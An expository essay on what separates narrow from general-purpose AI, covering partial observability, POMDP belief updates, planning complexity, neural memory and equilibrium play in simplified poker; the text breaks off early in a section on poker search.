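# Hidden States, Unpredictable Outcomes and Unknown Rules: The Hurdles Between Narrow and General-Purpose AI

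## What separates a narrow system from a general-purpose one

Engineers design or train a narrow artificial intelligence system to perform one task or a small family of related tasks. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2022) gave the usual examples: systems that recognise images and speech, classify skin cancers, or play *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go. These systems match or beat people at their own task but are useless for the others. *If We Succeed*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), defines general-purpose AI, the older ambition, as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people, or groups of people, perform well.

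The word "quickly" in that definition excludes a system that becomes excellent at a job only after a million failed attempts. The definition also covers groups, so the standard includes work that no single person can do, such as that of a hospital or a construction firm. Russell also rejects a single numerical scale from narrow to general, because a system can be very good at one thing and unable to do another. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program.

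The definition still has a weakness that Russell himself had pointed out two years earlier. Most attempts to define generality, he said, amount to saying that humans are general because they can do everything humans do. His own definition also measures AI against humans, so it sets a goal without identifying the obstacles between a Go program and that goal. He addressed those obstacles in a different proposal.

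### Relaxing the assumptions one at a time

Stuart Russell described a way to move from narrow to general-purpose AI in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020). Researchers would start with a decision problem that machines already handle superbly and list the restrictions that make it manageable. They would then relax those restrictions and work out how to keep the decisions just as good. Inventing variants such as chess with three queens does not count as progress, because they keep the same basic restrictions.

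Russell started with Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the world champion, Ke Jie, in 2017. Russell named several ways the game differs from ordinary life. Everything that matters in Go is visible on the board, but much of the world is hidden, and an agent can at best infer some of it by accumulating information over time. An agent in the world also has to learn many of the rules as it goes along, while the rules of Go are known in advance. A game of Go lasts only a couple of hundred turns, with only a couple of hundred legal moves at each.

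AlphaGo's method depends directly on these properties. The program combined a learned judgement of positions with a search through possible continuations, which Russell says went 40 or 50 moves deep or more. The search starts from the current position, which is fully visible on the board, and uses the rules to work out exactly which position follows each candidate move. If part of the board were covered, the search would have many possible starting positions instead of one. If the program lacked the rules for captures, it could not generate the next position.

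The number of choices is a different sort of obstacle, one of size. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, but it is small beside Russell's example of the human body. A person has about 600 muscles and could in principle activate each about ten times a second, which makes 6,000 actions a second and nearly two trillion in a ten-year plan. Nobody plans in that much detail, and a large part of the difficulty of long tasks lies in how people and machines avoid doing so.

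Textbooks also consider whether an action's outcome is certain, a property Russell left off his list in the conversation. An environment is deterministic if the current state and the action fix the next state, and stochastic if they fix only the probabilities of various next states. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* contrasts a program that deletes a file and can predict the result from the state of the file system with a teacher who explains a concept and cannot be sure what the students will take from it. Placing a stone is deterministic, like deleting the file. Backgammon is stochastic because players see the whole board and know all the rules but cannot know which moves the next dice roll will allow.

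In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled that the algorithms for two-player games without chance do not work for backgammon, which needed a new one. He took this as a sign that something was missing, because a person who has learned chess can go on to learn backgammon without an engineer supplying a new algorithm. In his view, each method in AI textbooks is designed for particular assumptions about the environment and stops working when those assumptions fail. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.2*, similarly describe the whole field as making simplifying assumptions and gradually reducing them, in various combinations.

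The properties are largely independent, so their combinations matter. Schulte's university lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents*, classify backgammon, poker and taxi driving by visibility and chance. The table uses those classifications, takes Go from Russell's comparison, and applies the same tests to running a shop.

| Task | Is the relevant state visible? | Are outcomes certain? | Are the rules known at the start? | Choices and length |
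|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes, apart from the opponent's choice of reply | Yes | About 200 moves to choose from, about 200 turns |
| Backgammon | Yes | No, because of the dice | Yes | Few choices, short games |
| Poker | No, opponents' cards are hidden | No, because of the deal | Yes | Few types of action, short hands |
| Driving | No, vehicles block the view and other drivers' intentions are hidden | No | Partly: traffic law is, the grip of this road in this weather is not | Continuous steering and braking, minutes to hours |
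| Running a shop | No, customers' wants and rivals' plans are hidden | No | Mostly not: the owner must learn how sales respond to prices | Open-ended choices, months to years |

Hidden state and unknown rules are especially easy to confuse. *Task Environments*, Alex's reading notes on the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, records two examples that distinguish them. In solitaire, the player knows every rule but cannot see the face-down cards. In an unfamiliar computer game, the player may see the whole map but have no idea what the buttons do.

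### The formal models

Researchers write these distinctions down with two mathematical models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave definitions of both that are still serviceable. Suppose a household robot has to find a mug somewhere in a flat and bring it to a person in the living room. The simpler model, the Markov decision process or MDP, has four components, (S, A, T, R):

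- S is the set of states. Here a state records which room the robot is in, where the mug is, and whether the gripper is holding it.
- A is the set of actions: go to the next room, open a cupboard, grasp, hand over the mug.
- T is the transition function, which expresses the dynamics. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. If grasps succeed nine times in ten, T assigns 0.9 to the state in which the gripper holds the mug and 0.1 to the state in which the mug is still on the shelf.
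- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, say +10 for handing over the mug and −1 for every other action, to discourage dawdling.

A state is "Markov" if it and the current action are enough to fix the probabilities of what comes next, so that knowing the earlier history would add nothing. If a low battery weakens the robot's grip, for example, the state must include the battery level to be Markov.

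The agent's task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible over time. With a fixed horizon of k steps it maximises the expected sum of k rewards. Without one, it usually maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 10 that lies twenty steps ahead counts for about 3.6 now. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the sum has another reading: it equals the total reward the agent would expect if, at every step, there were a probability of 1 − γ (here 5 percent) that the whole business ended.

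In an MDP the robot always knows the state, including where the mug is, which rather defeats the purpose of a search. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds two components, making (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive. Here the camera reports either "mug" or "no mug".
- O is the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. If plates sometimes block the view, opening the right cupboard might produce the report "mug" with probability 0.8.

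A policy can no longer map states to actions, because the robot does not know the state. If the policy used only the latest observation, the robot would do the same thing in every place that looked the same, and could keep opening one empty cupboard forever. It therefore needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent maintain a belief state, which is its probability distribution over possible states, and choose actions based on it. Their model treats actions that gather information like any other actions. Opening a cupboard changes the world a little and reveals something about it, and the agent weighs both effects together.

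However, Kaelbling and colleagues make the large assumption that the agent has a complete and correct model of the dynamics. The robot does not know where the mug is, but it does know that its grasps succeed nine times in ten and that its camera misses a mug one time in five. A new robot would not know these rates.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adapts the POMDP to that situation by adding two variables, e for the environment, such as a particular home, restaurant or office, and g for the task. The transition and observation probabilities depend on e. The agent is told the task but generally not the environment. It chooses each action from a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, g), where hₜ is the history of its observations and actions so far. The goal is a single policy that earns high expected reward averaged over many environments and tasks, which comes close to a mathematical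 version of Russell's definition. The agent now also needs memory to learn how its environment works. Even a robot that could see everything in the flat would need its history, because its past grasps are evidence of how well grasping works there.

The problem can be written down but not solved exactly. In the conversation with Pinker, Russell remarked that if computation were free, an agent could formulate the unknown POMDP of the entire universe, solve it, take the first action, and then solve it again after the next observation, roughly every millisecond. Nothing can do that, and he had noted in 2017 that machines cannot compute perfect play even on a chessboard, which is tiny and fully visible. Each relaxed assumption makes the model more faithful but the exact answer harder to compute, so practical methods are approximations.

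### Three kinds of ignorance

The robot may not know the current state of the world, what will happen, or how the world works. A coin example shows why these distinctions matter. A sensible forecaster with no reason to favour either side would put the chance of heads at 50 percent for a fair coin that has been tossed and covered, a fair coin about to be tossed, and a bent coin of unknown bias about to be tossed.

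The forecasts respond differently to evidence. Looking under the hand reveals how the covered coin landed. Earlier tosses of the fair coin don't help predict the next one, so that forecast stays at 50 percent. Tossing the bent coin provides evidence about its bias. If the forecaster's prior treated every possible bias as equally likely, then after eight heads in ten tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75 percent. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the fair toss aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance itself, and the uncertainty about the bias epistemic, meaning that more data can reduce it.

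Each of these problems calls for a different response from an agent. If a mug might be in either of two cupboards, a robot can look and remember what it saw. If a grasp may fail however well the robot understands grasping, it can only choose actions that leave it in a tolerable position either way, such as lifting the mug over the counter rather than over the tiles. If it does not know how often its gripper slips on wet glass, it has to find out by trying, which takes time and may break a few glasses.

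Zhu sorts the established methods along similar lines. When the dynamics are known and the state is visible, an engineer can compute good actions directly using control theory and dynamic programming. When the dynamics are known but the state is hidden, the engineer must also estimate the state from observations. When the dynamics are unknown, the agent must learn from data, either by estimating the dynamics or by improving its behaviour through experience.

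The boundaries between these hurdles depend on how the problem is described. As Alex notes from the textbook, a deterministic environment can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. A mug may seem to slip at random because the camera cannot detect a film of oil on its handle. With a better sensor, the agent could detect the oil, and the slip would no longer look random.

### Learning by reward and learning from text

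Reinforcement learning is the main family of methods for improving behaviour through experience. The agent acts, observes the resulting state and reward, and adjusts either its estimates of the value of different states or its policy directly. Some versions also learn a model of the dynamics and use it to plan. Russell credits reinforcement learning with satisfactory results on backgammon and Go, at a time when the older algorithms from economics and operations research typically handled up to a million states. Its drawback is the amount of trial and error it needs. Trials are quick in a simulator, where the programmer can reset the game, but Zhu points out that in a real kitchen they are slow, can damage things, and often cannot start again from the same conditions.

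Language models instead get much of their knowledge from text. Each is a very large neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on examples and with reinforcement learning. Zhu explains that predicting text teaches a model more than grammar because the text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Predicting the next words of a repair manual requires some grasp of what a mechanic would do next, and predicting those of an accident report requires some grasp of what happens when a brake fails. To turn a language model into an agent, developers surround it with a harness, software that passes it observations, carries out the actions it produces (such as running a program or searching a database), returns the results and manages the record of what has happened. In POMDP terms, the model acts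 as the policy and the record supplies the history, as far as the harness preserves it.

The frontier models of 2026 are no longer narrow in the sense that the word had in 2019. One trained model can reason through unfamiliar questions, use software tools and work interactively on problems from many fields, where earlier systems needed separate engineering for each. Russell did not expect deep learning to produce systems this broad. In 2020 he said that he just smiled when people proposed to exceed human intelligence by making deep-learning systems a thousand times larger, and in 2022 he called their language understanding brittle and often parrot-like. His list of restrictions does not depend on that forecast, so we can still ask how far each one limits current systems. A robot controlled by a model trained on much of the internet can make a very good guess about where the mugs are kept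 in an unfamiliar flat. It still cannot see through a cupboard door, its gripper may slip, and if this particular cupboard opens only when someone lifts the handle first, it will have to find that out.

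## Keeping track of a state that is partly hidden

A robot that cannot see through a cupboard door can still keep a running estimate of what is behind it. Each time it moves or looks, it revises the probabilities in this estimate, called its belief state. If it knows the dynamics and how often its sensors err, probability theory determines exactly how it should revise them.

### Updating a belief

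Suppose an agent holds the belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It first predicts where the action has led. For every possible new state s′ it adds up all the ways of getting there:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

It then weights each prediction by how well that state explains the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The divisor is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This second step is Bayes' rule, with b̄ as the prior and b′ as the posterior.

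Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises when it gets there, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and the robot stays put if it hits a wall. The robot starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares, then moves east twice without seeing the goal. The table gives its belief after each step of the calculation.

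| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predict: first move east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correct: no goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Predict: second move east | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Correct: no goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The robot has seen nothing distinctive, yet it is now fairly sure that it is in the last square. If it had been in square 2, moving east would probably have taken it to the goal. Since it doesn't see the goal, it is less likely to have been in square 2.

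The update needs only the old belief, the action and the new observation. Two robots with different pasts but the same belief will therefore give the same probabilities to everything that could happen next, and the same policy will be best for both. Statisticians call such a summary of the past a sufficient statistic. A single best guess would not be enough, because a robot that is 51 percent sure of its location may need to look for a landmark, while one that is 99 percent sure can continue with its task.

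The belief captures everything about the past that matters, so a POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is its average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. This is harmless as long as the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, but a wrong model can make it confident and mistaken.

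### The tiger problem

The standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, puts an agent in front of two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

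At the start each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 points on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is there rises to

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

and opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still a bad bet, because the tiger costs ten times what the reward pays. A second sound from the left gives

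(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

and the same door is now worth about +6.7. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the two would have cancelled and the belief would be back at 0.5. Only the difference between the counts matters, so the agent can replace its belief with a small counter. The optimal policy for indefinite play, with a discount on later rewards, is to listen until one side leads by two and then open the other door.

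The sounds are valuable because they change which door the agent opens and when, even though they don't affect the tiger. Under this policy, the agent listens about 2.7 times per round on average and gains about 4 points per round after listening penalties. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the gain to about 5.2 points per round, but the longer rounds would lower the average per step from 1.08 points to 0.98.

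The agent has to look several steps ahead to see any of this. Suppose we add a fourth action, doing nothing, with a reward of zero. An agent that compares only immediate rewards would choose it forever, since listening loses 1 point and opening a door at random loses 45 on average. In the original game with two steps left, the optimal policy is to listen, whatever the agent believes about where the tiger is. Opening a door first would put the tiger behind a random door again and waste the last step, while listening first leaves the agent better informed when it chooses.

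An agent that hears less accurately needs more memory. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85 to 65 percent, the optimal policy was to wait for a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens on average. They also point out that no general formula based on a problem's size bounds the memory an optimal policy needs. Some tiny problems with no fixed end require infinite memory.

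### Why exact planning is out of reach

A plan for the tiger problem must be a tree rather than a simple list of actions, because what the agent should do next depends on what it hears. After each action, the tree has one branch for each possible observation. With three actions and two sounds, there are 3¹⁵ possible trees (about 14 million) for four steps and about 10⁴⁸⁸ for ten.

Most of these trees are not the best choice at any belief, and a graph shows which ones to discard. The expected value of a fixed tree is an average of its values in each state, weighted by belief, so plotted against belief it is a straight line. The best achievable value at each belief is the highest line there. With one step left, three lines survive. Opening the left door is best if the probability that the tiger is on the left is below 0.1, opening the right door is best if it is above 0.9, and listening is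 best in between. The upper edge of the lines is lowest where the agent is least sure, which shows the value of information. Kaelbling and colleagues built an exact algorithm that finds the surviving lines without listing every tree, but it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

Better programming will not remove the difficulty in general. When the state is visible and there are at most K states, K actions and K steps, planning takes only about K⁴ operations, according to Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. When the state is hidden, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer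 scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case. Computing an optimal policy in advance would probably not help either, even with unlimited time, because an agent most likely could not store and use the policy efficiently.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, unless some widely believed conjectures are false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal policy. Policies without memory are easy to write down, but finding the best one is still NP-hard, and even the best one may be arbitrarily worse than a policy with memory.

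Dobson and colleagues describe two ways in which the computation needed for planning grows very quickly. If an agent plans for every possible history, the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. If it plans for beliefs instead, it has to cover a space with almost as many dimensions as there are states. Even when every probability is rounded to the nearest 10 percent, there are about 20 million beliefs for 20 states and 43 trillion for 100.

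The problem is harder if the task has no fixed end. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm, however slow, can always determine whether a plan exists whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, showed that this is true even for a system with seven states and fixed dynamics, in which the agent observes nothing and only chooses a sequence of actions. Only the starting probabilities vary from case to case, yet no algorithm can always determine whether some sequence makes the chance of ending in a particular state greater than one in seven.

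Even with only seven states, no algorithm can solve the problem in general, because a belief over those states consists of real numbers, and the digits of a real number can encode a text of any length. Rote chooses the dynamics so that each action appends a word to each of two such texts, and the probability crosses the threshold only if the texts are identical. Deciding whether some sequence of word pairs can make the two texts match is the Post correspondence problem, which has been known for decades to be undecidable.

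These theorems matter less to a working engineer than their wording suggests. They concern the hardest problems of each kind, while the tiger problem has an exact solution that can be stated in one sentence. Discounting also makes undecidability much less of a problem. Rewards in the far future then count for almost nothing, so a long finite plan can come as close as one likes to the best possible value, although finding it may take far too long. This is why Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate answers only for goals without discounting, such as eventually reaching a destination.

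### When observations reveal enough

So far the agent has known the dynamics and the error rates of its sensors. An agent that has to learn them faces a further obstacle, which *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) explains with a combination lock. Pressing the right button at each step keeps the lock in a good condition. Any wrong button puts it in a bad condition for the rest of the attempt, and the two conditions look the same until the end. With ten buttons and twelve presses, the agent has to try the 10¹² combinations one by one. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the lock clicked after each correct press, the agent could find the right buttons one at a time, in at most about 120 attempts.

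Liu and colleagues turn the click into a condition. They call a POMDP weakly revealing if different states, and different mixtures of states, lead to measurably different observations. Mixtures can look identical even when the individual states do not. Imagine four rooms and a sensor that flashes one of two colours at random in each: red or blue in room 1, green or yellow in room 2, red or green in room 3, and blue or yellow in room 4. Each room has a different pair of colours. But a robot that is equally likely to be in room 1 or 2 will see all four colours equally often, and so will one that is equally likely to be in room 3 or 4. If the robot sees only one flash per visit, no amount of data can tell these two situations apart.

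For weakly revealing problems, Liu and colleagues give a learning method that needs only a polynomial number of attempts. The agent keeps every model that explains its past observations nearly as well as the best one does. It then picks the one that predicts the highest reward and acts as if that model were true. If the agent earns the predicted reward, it has found a good policy; otherwise, the new observations are evidence against the model. The method also works when a single observation reveals too little but several in a row are informative. The number of attempts then grows exponentially with the number of consecutive observations needed, and they prove that this is unavoidable. The guarantee covers only the amount of data, and choosing the model with the highest predicted reward still takes exponential computing time in the worst case.

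*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) addresses the computing time needed by agents that know the model. It assumes that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict differ by at least a fraction γ of that amount. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random one otherwise meets this condition with γ = ½. The condition doesn't restrict the dynamics, which is sensible because engineers can often buy a better sensor but can seldom change how the world behaves.

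Under this condition, an agent that starts with a wrong belief soon corrects it. The expected gap between its belief and the correct one after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S, where S is the number of states. For the half-reliable sensor and 100 states, the gap falls below 0.01 within about 143 steps. The agent can therefore forget anything older with almost no loss, however long the task lasts. This reduces the planning time from exponential to quasipolynomial, or roughly n raised to the power log n. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) later extended this result to agents that also have to learn the model.

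In November 2026 Dobson and colleagues weakened the condition for planning. They require only that someone who sees a single observation can guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The four rooms fail the test about mixtures but pass this one, because each colour occurs in just two rooms and a coin toss between them is right half the time. If ρ is ½, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a thousand, so at least one recent guess was almost certainly right. If the agent knew which, it could work out its current belief from that point and ignore everything before. Since it doesn't, it keeps probabilities for when the last correct guess occurred. These few numbers replace the whole history, even in problems where the effect of an early mistake never fades. The new condition is also easy to check, since a standard linear program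 finds the best ρ, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

These results do not provide a practical method. A plan that covers every history of 143 steps is as infeasible as one that covers every history of a thousand, and under a standard conjecture no algorithm can run in polynomial time. Planning and learning also remain different problems. The combination lock has only two conditions at each step, so a coin toss meets Dobson's test with ρ = ½. Planning is trivial once the code is known, but learning the code still takes 10¹² attempts. The theorems do explain why so many real problems with hidden states are manageable: sensors usually reveal something, and old information usually stops mattering.

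### Filters and approximate planners

Engineers had been tracking hidden states for decades before these guarantees existed. The Kalman filter, from 1960, represents the belief as a bell curve, so it stores only a best estimate and a measure of spread. Suppose a vehicle predicts that it is 10 metres along a track, with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 reads 12 metres. The filter moves the estimate 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of the way to the reading. The new estimate is 11.6 metres and the variance falls to 0.8. If the dynamics are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, this update is exact, and it takes very little computation.

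A bell curve has only one peak, though. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A Kalman filter's best estimate would fall somewhere between the two, on a floor where the robot almost certainly is not.

A particle filter can keep both possibilities. It represents the belief as a set of perhaps several thousand guesses, called particles. At each step it moves every particle at random according to the dynamics, weights it by how well it explains the new observation, and then draws a new set in which heavily weighted particles appear more often. If the robot passes a sign that exists only on the seventh floor, the particles on the fourth floor disappear. The method works with almost any dynamics, as long as some particle is close to the true state. When the state has many dimensions, that can require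 too many particles to compute.

A filter supplies the belief but does not choose the action. Point-based planners choose actions by ignoring most of the belief space. They simulate the agent to find beliefs it is likely to reach, and for each of those they keep only the best line in the geometric picture above. For example, an agent in the tiger problem will never hold a belief of 0.6, so a planner need not work out what to do there. These planners can handle far larger problems than exact algorithms can, but Dobson and colleagues note that no practical planner comes with guarantees on both its running time and the quality of its result.

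### Memory in neural networks

Filters and planners need a model of the dynamics and the sensors. When nobody can write one down, the usual approach is to train a neural network on experience so that it learns what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, warned that a standard method such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, may never converge if it treats each observation as the state.

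A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and computes the new list from the old one and the latest observation. This is the same arrangement as the belief update, except that training determines both what the numbers mean and how they change. Each step takes the same amount of computation, but the network must keep or discard information before later observations show whether it matters. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps the record of observations itself. At each step it can use whichever earlier items are relevant, as long as they are in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once.

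Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that small transformers compute belief states without being told to. A simple process in their paper shows why this might help. It repeats the sequence 0, 1, random digit, and an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. Before seeing anything, the observer should give 0 and 1 equal chances. After seeing 1 and then 0, the chances are again equal, but the observer now knows that the next digit is not the random one. If that digit is a 0, a 1 must follow, whereas at the very start, a 0 would have made a 1 only two-thirds likely. To predict well later, a network therefore has to distinguish these two situations, even though its next prediction is the same in both.

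In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of a process with three hidden states. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs form an intricate fractal pattern. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity, 64 numbers for each position in the text, to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the map's output. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the map had not created it.

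They then used a process that emits two random digits followed by a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched those between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched those between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The information about beliefs was spread over several layers and had partly disappeared by the last, which only has to produce the next prediction.

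This is good evidence that learning to predict can produce belief updating without anyone designing it. However, the processes were tiny, and the networks chose no actions. Reading a belief out of a network with a map also does not prove that the network uses that belief. For a large language model working in an office or a code base, nobody can write down the correct belief to compare with the model's.

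A transformer is also limited in what it can track internally. It runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the history. Suppose five cups are rearranged by a long list of swaps. A recurrent network with suitable weights can update the arrangement after every swap, but a transformer that has to name the final arrangement at once must combine all the swaps within its layers. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds (that the class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹), no transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can do that for lists of every length. Models that reason in text before they answer can avoid this limit by writing down the arrangement after each swap, because every token they write gives them another pass through their layers.

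An agent built on a language model also has a finite context window, so on a long job the harness must eventually delete or summarise old turns. Like a belief state, the summary should keep whatever still affects the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose the mug was equally likely to be in either of two cupboards, and the robot has opened one and seen no mug. Its camera misses a mug one time in five, so there is still a one-in-six chance that the mug is in that cupboard. If the summary records only that the robot has searched the first cupboard, and the robot then finds no mug in the second, it may conclude that there is no mug.

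## Hidden information held by other agents

A mug stays where someone left it no matter how a robot searches for it. A poker player's cards are also fixed, but the player chooses what to reveal about them, knowing that an opponent draws conclusions from every bet.

This undermines the belief update at one particular point. To update, an agent needs the probability of its observation in each possible state. For a camera, that is an error rate, which an engineer can measure. For an opponent's bet, it is the opponent's policy:

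Pr(card | bet) ∝ Pr(card) × Pr(bet | card)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The opponent chooses the last factor, and a sensible opponent takes into account how the observer reacts to bets. If the observer folds easily, it pays to bet with bad cards, and a bet then becomes weak evidence of good ones. Neither player can work out what to believe without knowing the other's policy, and neither can choose a policy without knowing how the other will respond. Game theory deals with this circle by solving for both policies at once.

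### Why the best policy bluffs at random

Suppose Ben holds a queen, and both players know it. Ann is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, and Ben cannot see which. Each player puts one chip in the pot. Ann can then check or bet another chip. If she checks, the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Ben can either fold and give Ann the pot, or call by adding another chip, after which the higher card wins. This is a simplified version of Kuhn poker, a three-card game that *IFlowNets* (2026) and many other papers use to test new methods.

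With a king, Ann loses nothing by betting, so she always bets. With a jack, she bluffs with probability b. The table shows her average gain per hand against two ways Ben might respond.

| How often Ann bluffs with a jack | Chance that a bet comes from a jack | Ann's gain if Ben always folds | Ann's gain if Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One time in three | 25% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
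| Always | 50% | 1 | 0 |

In general, Ann gains b chips per hand if Ben folds to every bet and (1 − b)/2 if he calls every bet. If Ben knows her policy, he will choose whichever response gives her less. She therefore guarantees herself the most by making the two equal, at b = 1/3. Ben also has to mix calling and folding. With a jack, Ann loses 1 chip if she checks, while if she bluffs she wins 1 if Ben folds and loses 2 if he calls. Bluffing and checking have the same average result for her when he calls two-thirds of the time.

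This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium: neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If Ann follows any fixed rule for her jacks, she is not guaranteed a profit. A lone agent in a POMDP never needs to randomise, because at every belief some action is at least as good as the others. But Ann randomises to control how much her bets reveal. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) gives the same reason for randomising in full-scale poker.

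An equilibrium strategy protects a player but does not take full advantage of a weak opponent. If Ben folds to every bet, Ann could earn 1 chip per hand instead of a third of a chip by always bluffing, but she would earn nothing once he noticed and began to call. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to exploit such opponents by giving it a record of earlier hands and a varied set of weak players to face. The agent learned to exploit weak players, including kinds it had not faced in training, without doing worse against equilibrium players.

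### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Full-scale poker is too large to solve with algebra like this. The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, in which a program plays both sides repeatedly and keeps a tally of what it should have done. It keeps a separate tally for every action at every information set, which is a situation as it looks to the player who must act. "I hold a jack and nobody has bet" is one information set, whatever the other player holds. Each round has four steps:

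1. At each information set, the program gives actions probabilities in proportion to their positive tallies. If no tally is positive, it gives them equal probabilities.
2. It calculates what each action would earn against the opponent's current policy, and what the current mixture earns.
3. It adds the difference, which is the regret for not having played that action, to the action's tally. It first weights the regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game to this point. The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there, which explains the word "counterfactual".
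4. It adds the current policy to a running average.

Suppose Ann and Ben both start by choosing at random, except that Ann bets every king. With a jack, a bluff loses 0.5 chips on average and a check loses 1, so her mixture loses 0.75. Leaving out the weight, which is the same for every jack, her regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking, so in round two she bluffs every time. Ben, following his own tallies, now calls every time, so a bluff loses 2 chips, while a check would have lost 1. Ann's total regrets become 0.25 for bluffing and 0.75 for checking, so in round three she bluffs a quarter of the time. In round four she stops bluffing.

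The current policy can keep swinging like this, but the average policy approaches one bluff in three for Ann and two calls in three for Ben. In any two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average policy approaches an equilibrium. The upper bound on its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

Without this averaging, two learning agents can keep adapting to each other's latest policy without settling. *BluffJAX* (2026) measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win against a policy. On Kuhn poker, two standard reinforcement-learning methods did better than random play but tended to oscillate. Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to estimate the regrets, came close to equilibrium in 100 rounds, but it struggled on Leduc poker, a slightly larger game.

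### Searching over public beliefs

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the game tree of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at more than 10¹⁶⁴ nodes, far too many for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to visit. Libratus, which beat four top professionals in 2017, needed over 15 million core-hours even though it grouped similar situations together.

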